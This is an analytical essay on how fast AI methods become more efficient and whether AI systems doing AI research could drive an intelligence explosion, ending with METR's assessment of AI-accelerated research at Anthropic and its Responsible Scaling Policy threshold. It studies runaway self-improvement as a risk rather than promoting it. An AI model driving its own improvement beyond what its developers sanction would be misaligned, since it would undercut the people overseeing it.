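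AlphaZero did more than a thousand times as much calculation per second as Stockfish, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions. It judged each position with a neural network that took about 3 billion arithmetic operations, while Stockfish applied a set of quick rules that took its processors about 2,000 steps. The smaller number of positions therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero was a thousand times as efficient.

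| Player | Positions per second | Calculations per second (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| Human master | up to 3 | 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's figure for the whole brain) |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Stockfish, 2018 match | 60 million | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | special chess chips, so hard to compare |
| Stockfish on a home computer from 1994 | under 10,000 | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> |

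The last row comes from a 2020 test by the astronomer Michael Hippke, who limited a 2016 version of Stockfish to the computation that older machines could have supplied. He found that it would have played at about 3,000 Elo on a home computer from 1997, well above Kasparov, so the right program could have beaten him without a supercomputer. It would have dropped to Kasparov's level only on a 486, a processor sold in 1994.

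Hippke's ratings come mostly from games between programs, and such ratings don't exactly match human ones. The test also leaves out the work of developing Stockfish. Its developers had tested thousands of small changes in many millions of practice games, on computers far faster than a 486.

AlphaZero would have been nearly useless on the same machine. Its network would have needed about 40 seconds to evaluate one position, so it could have evaluated only four in three minutes. AlphaZero was the better program in 2018 but would have been the worse one in 1994, so which program is more efficient depends on how much computation is available. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that ran quickly on ordinary processors. The new version easily beat the old one, even though it examined fewer positions per second.

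Researchers have tried the same kind of experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 2019 solvers on a 1999 computer and early-2000s solvers on a 2019 computer. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better methods had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

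### Estimating progress in language models

Such a clean swap is rarely possible with language models, because developers change the method, the size of the model and the training text all at once. Ho and colleagues separated these effects statistically. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training text and score at predicting words in standard collections, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which error falls as the numbers of parameters and training tokens rise. Then they assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has, and that both advantages grow by a fixed percentage each year. They estimated the two percentages by finding the values that best fitted the scores.

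Since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the two advantages combine by

1/T = 1/T<sub>N</sub> + 1/T<sub>D</sub>,

where T<sub>N</sub> and T<sub>D</sub> are the times in which effective parameters and effective data double, and T is the time in which effective computation doubles. If the first took 12 months and the second 24, effective computation would double every 8. That happens to be about the result they found: the computation needed for a given score halved every 8 months or so, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

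Later estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, estimated 16 to 60. Because the rate compounds, small differences between yearly estimates become very large over a decade.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over ten years at that rate |
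|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 380 times |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 17 million times |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 6 times | 60 million times |
| Scher, low end | 16 times | 1 trillion times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at how well models predict text after the main stage of training. Epoch AI used benchmark scores, which also benefit from later training in answering questions and reasoning. Scher asked how little computation a new model needs to match one that was once the world's best. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers without counting the computation that went into the large one. His figure may therefore be right for developers who are catching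 up but a poor guide to how fast the leaders' methods improve.

The data are also poor. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, so researchers estimate it. The models that used the best methods were often also the largest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the 2024 estimate, argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

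### Gains that grow with the size of the model

The 2024 estimate implies that models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions could account for a gain that large, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without each of the main innovations of the period and measured how much computation each one saved.

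Most of the changes saved little computation. Changes to how a network represents word order, keeps its numbers in a stable range or adjusts its parameters each made it less than twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. A model that combined the changes was 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the researchers had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unaccounted for.

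They attribute this to a few innovations that save more computation as models get bigger. The most important was replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another and underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a high level of error, which small models can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of large models in 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much.

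The gap between two methods can widen as their error falls. Suppose an old method needs 1,000 times as much computation each time it halves its error, a new method needs 100 times as much, and both start with the same error and the same amount of computation. After one halving the old method has used 10 times as much computation as the new one, after two halvings 100 times, and after three 1,000 times. Similarly, the advantage of merging in the sorting programs grew with the number of cards.

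A change in how developers allocate computation also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues' results, extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, break down as follows.

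| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| **All together** | **about 3,360 times** |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, and better training data could explain some of it.

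This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it in the usual way would take about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, roughly a hundred thousand times less than the 2023 runs. The researchers also admit that LSTMs have had much less tuning than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. But when they made the difference between the two curves a quarter larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

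If they are right, how much more efficient a transformer is than an LSTM depends on how much computation is used. A decade of better methods would have made someone using 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years, while the largest companies became thousands of times more efficient.

The yearly rate also depends on which design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models get 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same date, they are always about twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. The yearly gain over LSTMs comes from building larger models and requires no new inventions. If spending on computation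 stopped growing, much of what researchers record as algorithmic progress might stop too.

### Google DeepMind's projection

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a research scientist at Google DeepMind, brought these rates into the news in November 2026. It summarises a longer report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a problem.

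Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends of the last decade. Every year, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so "effective compute" would grow ten-billionfold over ten years. 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, retells the report's thought experiment in which the models stop improving but the trend continues. A company that could run 1,000 human-level AIs at the start could run 100 million five years later.

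Only part of this growth comes from efficiency, because spending more buys more minds without making any of them more efficient. Over ten years, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 58, better methods 59,000 and higher spending 9,500.

The projection most newspapers repeated leaves out the growth in spending. Hardware and methods together improve by a factor of 4.5 a year, which the report rounds down to 4. At that rate, a task that takes a billion dollars' worth of computation today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices have recently fallen faster. The report cites one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year and another in which it fell by a factor of 13, though competition between companies contributed to both.

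All of this assumes that the trends last another ten years. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, rightly describes the figures as extrapolations, not firm predictions. The calculation also treats the task as fixed. The paper behind the calculation acknowledges that people may want larger models for much of their work, and that in fields such as computer security, cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. A company's total bill could then rise even though each task it already did cost less.

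The trends may also not be independent. If the threefold gain from better methods has come partly from building larger models, it can't simply continue after spending levels off, though the billion-dollar example assumes it does. The report does cite a separate study of freely available models, in which the efficiency of running them improved about threefold a year at fixed scores. But small models often become capable by learning from larger ones, so even this rate could depend on developers continuing to build larger ones.

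Ten times the effective compute also doesn't mean ten times the ability. Genewein and colleagues say that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation, exponential growth in computation would produce only linear progress. They still think AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, because people can copy a program, speed it up and let its copies share what they learn. These are good reasons to expect groups of AIs to get more done than groups of people, but they would hold even if each copy used more computation than a brain.

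### Rates that change

The rate of improvement can change within one field, as it did in linear programming. This is a way of finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes. Ho and colleagues collect figures showing that better software made solvers over 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7 times as fast each year, which is close to the rate for language models. Between about 2001 and 2020, solvers became only 9 times as fast, or about 12% faster each year. The figures for the two periods come from studies that used different problems, and a speed-up leaves out problems that older programs couldn't solve at all. In the related field of mixed-integer programming, where some quantities have to be whole numbers, recent progress has consisted largely of solving previously unsolvable problems. Still, extending the 1988–1995 rate for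 another twenty years would have overestimated the speed-up by a factor of tens of millions.

Progress can also speed up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' scores at predicting a fixed set of its own code that was not in their training data. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

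That doesn't mean efficiency is rising seven times as fast, because log-perplexity measures the result and not the computation behind it. OpenAI could have produced the same curve with old methods and much larger computers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the improvement mainly to its long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. To work out how much came from better methods, we would need to know how much computation each model used.

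### The room above the brain

Even a perfect measurement of the gain in efficiency only compares new programs with old ones. If models are 22,000 times as efficient as they were in 2012, that may show how inefficient the early models were. To learn how much more efficient than the human brain a mind could be, we have to compare programs with the brain.

Stockfish can match the best human chess player with a small fraction of the computation, though it can't do anything else. Carlsmith estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while a 486 processor running Stockfish does 7 × 10<sup>7</sup>, about 14 million times fewer. Kasparov's brain was also handling other tasks, such as seeing and breathing, so suppose that only 1% of it was playing chess. The factor is then 140,000, or about 1,400 at the low end of Carlsmith's range.

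The brain may still need less computation than AI models do to learn a wide range of skills. Cannell estimated that 30 years of brain activity amounts to 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers have trained leading models with more than 10<sup>26</sup>, at least 10 to 1,000 times as much. The models know far more facts than any person but learn new jobs less well, so this doesn't compare equal abilities. If we ignore that difference, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, it would take roughly two to six years to train such a model with as little computation as a brain uses. Gains during those years would show how fast engineers were catching up with evolution, but not whether they could overtake it.

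The trend can't continue forever. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 every year for twenty years, a training run that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which is half a minute of brain activity by Carlsmith's estimate. If the model were still trained on 20 trillion tokens, that would allow about 1,400 operations per token, compared with 5 trillion today. A much better method might need far less text, but the model would still have to store and connect a large amount of knowledge. Progress at this rate will probably end well before then, and it could end before or after machines learn as efficiently as people do.

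## Whether more efficient designers would keep improving themselves

People have found most of the improvements in AI methods so far. If AI systems did this work instead, each improvement would also make the designers more efficient, and Good expected this loop to end in an intelligence explosion. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so the loop would speed up only if the designers improved faster than their problems got harder.

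### Self-improvement without a scale of intelligence

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers answered the objection that an intelligence explosion seems meaningless if general intelligence has no scale. His argument uses two capacities that don't have to be combined into one score. The first, G, might be skill at designing learning programs. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with more G. The second, H, might be skill at medical research, and it must rise when G does, at least up to a point. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes, G explodes and H rises with it.

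Much depends on the word "proportionately". If each generation of designers is 10% better than the one before, then after 25 generations they are about 11 times as good. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. "10% better" also requires a ratio scale, so Chalmers has replaced a scale for whole minds with a scale for one capacity. For efficiency, we can measure how much computation a system needs for a fixed piece of design work, as recent economic models do. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that these models therefore describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of research takes less and less computation. It treats this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

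Hanson doubts there is any single capacity to amplify. In a 2011 blog post he imagined a "betterness explosion", in which someone discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself and the theory, and soon controls the world. He finds this unbelievable, and he thinks intelligence, like betterness, is an average over many skills. His objection applies to Chalmers's G unless G really is one capacity. Designing AI systems takes mathematics, programming, chip design, good data and judgement about which experiments to run, and progress in one of these doesn't guarantee progress in the others. Hanson therefore expects improvement to come from a whole economy of specialists, as he did with Engelbart's tools.

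One of Thorstad's main objections is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more work. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another objection is that progress can stall when a single necessary input fails to improve. Chalmers had suggested that small differences in design ability have large effects, since Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. Turing's example shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but not that every later generation would gain as much.

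### Naam's square law

In early 2014, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difficulty in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) replied in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* that the question resembles Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, because nobody knows the terms precisely enough to answer it. The essayist Gwern replied at greater length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which quotes the posts and disputes nearly every step of their argument.

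Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. In chemistry, even the fastest and least accurate methods of simulating a molecule take four times as long when the molecule doubles in size. If designing minds gets harder at the same rate, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

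The 70% figure seems to come from taking the square root of the new system's ability, 2, which gives 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But by the same calculation, the original team, with an ability of 1, could only have built a system with an ability of 1. The second post uses a more consistent rule, in which a mind of ability 1 can create a mind of ability 2. Under the square law, a mind of ability *x* takes *x*² units of work to build, so the team must have supplied 4 units. The new system is twice as able, so it supplies 8 units and can build a mind of ability √8, or 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than its designer.

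The next systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence settles at 4, where a designer can only design a system as able as itself. The process therefore ends with a system four times as able as the whole team that started it, without an explosion. We can repeat the calculation for other assumptions about difficulty.

| Work needed for a mind of ability *x* | First four systems | Where the sequence settles |
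|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2, 4, 8, 16 | It never settles |
| *x*<sup>1.1</sup> | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| *x*<sup>1.5</sup> | 2, 3.17, 4.32, 5.30 | 8 |
| *x*² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| e<sup>*x*</sup> | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and the table supports this. But the limit might be three times the team's ability or two thousand times, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured. Gwern objects that defenders of the singularity never required endless growth. They care whether the improvements stop above the human level, and in every row of the table they do.

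Gwern also points out that an AI could never be limited to building something 70% as intelligent as itself, because it could copy itself. Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, but if each generation had *K* times as much for its design work, the square-law sequence would settle at 4*K* instead of 4. A thousand times as many computers would raise the limit to 4,000. This is a good reply to the claim that the square law makes advanced AI harmless, but it is less relevant to efficiency, because the extra growth comes from using more resources.

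A more basic problem with Naam's rule is that it gives each generation the same fixed period to design its successor and makes it start from nothing. If a system with an ability of 4 worked for two periods, it would do 32 units of work and could build a mind of ability 5.66. If designers could take longer or build on the previous design, the rule would produce slower and slower growth rather than a ceiling.

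Part of Gwern's essay disputes the broader argument that hard problems limit every mind alike. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, a computer can't feasibly try every route between 30 cities, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Small advantages can also add up. Based on their ratings, the chess program Komodo in 2016 would be expected to score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. These examples show that a modest lead in ability can have large consequences, but they don't show how quickly designing better AI gets harder.

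### Returns to research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to answer that question with a model in which progress accumulates. The model depends mainly on *r*, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. But every doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes

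2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is below 1 they slow down. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (1,024 times the efficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |
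| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 18,000 years |

Forethought's central estimate of *r* is about 1.2, and its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, the bottom and top rows of the table. The estimate starts from historical data comparing growth in research effort with growth in efficiency in fields such as computer vision. The researchers then adjust it for factors missing from the data, such as better software also making models more capable. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion in software would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

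The evidence on *r* is weak. Chess has unusually good records because Stockfish's developers log their tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate an *r* of about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compare estimates for computer vision, language models and programs that learn by trial and error. The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on research effort and results are very imperfect.

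Thorstad's example of chips supports his argument less than it seems to. The density of chips doubled roughly twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little more than four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* was about 5 even though ideas got harder to find. Chip research didn't explode, because better chips didn't replace the researchers and engineers who designed the next ones. The objection that ideas get harder to find is therefore incomplete until we know how fast the supply of research grows in response.

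Even with a high *r*, the doublings couldn't keep getting shorter forever. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the 20th would take 12 hours, and no AI company can design and train a large model in that time. Forethought proves that growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time, the length of one round of improvement, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a model that meets this condition. In his model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, and that factories can produce the new chips as fast as anyone can design them.

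Self-improvement can be fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. If each generation took at least a month and doubled efficiency, growth would settle at 12 doublings a year, or a factor of about 4,000. Growth would continue until something else ran out, such as training data or room for better algorithms.

The meaning of "infinite" also depends on the measure. In Forethought's example, a system that gets every answer right has an infinite average time between mistakes, but its percentage of correct answers is only 100%. Even if a system were infinitely efficient at one kind of task, we could not infer how well it would do at others, which is the gap between Chalmers's G and H.

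### The supply of computers for experiments

The calculation with *r* assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of its products. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training runs.

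How much this limits progress depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the amount of computation for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. If each can fully replace the other, total research might be (*L* + *K*)/2, and a thousand times as much thinking would give about 500 times as much research. If researchers need both, the total might be

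2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*).

In this case, the same thousandfold increase in thinking only doubles the amount of research, and any further increase would add nothing. Economists call the inputs substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

Two of the economics paper's authors had earlier tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by examining how leading AI companies divided their spending between researchers and chips as prices changed. In one version of their analysis, researchers and chips were good substitutes. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they were strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

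The dispute probably depends mostly on how large experiments must be to be useful. If methods become ten times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as its current one with a tenth of the computation, so it can run ten times as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A shortage of chips would then limit research less. But if the company instead trains a better model with as much computation as before, and only experiments near that size show what works, it can't run any more of them. Davidson has argued that capable AI researchers would also choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from each result. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much they could gain this way.

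Fixed hardware might limit progress in another way, because many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, as transformers did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula,

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computation available for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better methods add nothing until the company gets more chips. The authors also suggest a less discouraging explanation of the history. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

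### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from any feedback at all to fully automatic research. In their basic model it occurs if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

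Here *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. In Eth and Davidson's case, where AI does all the research, *e* × *c* is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles research effort. When people still do much of the work, the product can be lower.

The authors take *r* to be 1, because the efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from past models that *c* is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index. The condition then holds if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. This result doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit, because a different unit would change *e* and *c* but not their product.

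To estimate the actual increase, they compare two of Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for another of Anthropic's recent models, engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

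By this estimate, feedback was not yet strong enough. The true figure may well be lower than 9%, since the authors think the engineers overestimated their gains. They also point out that people's work is only one input to research, so making people four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones.

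Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. With the 9% figure, *r* × *e* × *c* is about 0.56. If that value held, then under the same model methods would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without feedback, because each gain would produce a further gain 56% as large, and so on. Progress would still depend on a growing supply of people and chips.

The conclusion also depends on *r*. The paper's survey of the evidence includes one estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation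 is therefore more useful for showing which numbers matter than for settling the question.

Two of the same authors reached a similar conclusion in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a single number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This compounding can begin before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be fast without it.

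An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only some of the methods a system needs. By Amdahl's law, if two necessary processes each take half the computation, making one of them a thousand times as efficient makes the whole system only about twice as efficient. Some methods also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double.

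Or the loop might continue but improve only a narrow set of abilities. AI systems learn most easily from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making programs faster and solving many mathematical problems. According to the paper, an acceleration in these abilities is more likely in the near term than one in everything of economic value. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode but be only weakly linked to H. Companies could get much better at training models that score well on benchmarks without getting models that can run a hospital. The link might strengthen later, since better mathematics and programming could help researchers find methods for other kinds of work.

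### An undiscovered method

These calculations all extrapolate from how AI has improved so far. Steven Byrnes thinks this will miss the most important change, which he expects to be the discovery of much better learning methods. In *Foom & Doom 1* he observes that existing AIs are nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People do this without help from any more intelligent being, so at least one learning method can produce minds capable of it.

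Byrnes thinks that a small group could find such a method, and that early versions would look like unimportant research projects. He guesses that once one of them did anything impressive, only zero to 30 person-years of further research might produce a system far better than people in nearly every field. He reasons that the core learning method is the hard part. Systems can't do much without it, and once they have it they need little more than training, speed and memory. If he is right, there would be no long series of doublings to measure, and we could learn little about what was coming from the *r* of today's software.

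The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made the best-known argument against sudden jumps. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies would then invest heavily in it, so the improvement would happen publicly and in several stages. The transformer's history gives this some support, since its largest advantage over older networks appeared only as companies spent years building bigger models.

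Byrnes could answer that neural networks attracted little commercial interest for decades before they began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, so a method can fall just short of being useful for a long time. But the method may not be simple. The human genome could encode a short learning rule or thousands of specialised adjustments that engineers would have to rediscover one at a time. The second possibility is closer to Hanson's view, and rediscovering the adjustments would take far more than 30 person-years.

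One of the two routes to faster progress could also lead to the other. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system built to improve benchmark scores might discover methods that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. So even if feedback is too weak to sustain an explosion with present methods, it might be strong enough to lead to the method Byrnes expects.

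## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

The strength of this loop depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the companies that could measure this publish very little. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to assess the speedup. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI.

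### Anthropic's own figures

In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer version of Claude made it run about 52 times as fast. These numbers measure the speed of the finished code, so the 17-fold increase doesn't mean that Claude became 17 times better at research. They also depend on how inefficient the original code was. In METR's speedrun experiment, where contestants had already spent nearly two years making the code more efficient, Opus 4.8 found a real speed-up of only about 1.5%.

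Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply for a researcher's total output, of which code is only a part. In every model he tried, total output more than doubled. But he assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to fourfold. Kwa warns that some of his colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

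In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index doesn't measure how much faster research went, but if people did as much as before and Claude's 26% was additional, the total would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as much. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude may lead the least important projects.

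Anthropic was more cautious about its overall speed. In February it published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey sample was small, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

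The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, but readers of the public version could easily have thought Anthropic was much further from doubling its speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

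The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

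The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's tests and risks, still found no sustained doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the card's estimate of the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Then, a few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, quotes the new wording in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

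### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

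Anthropic started the process behind the report, which Salvaggio calls "commissioned by Anthropic", but METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

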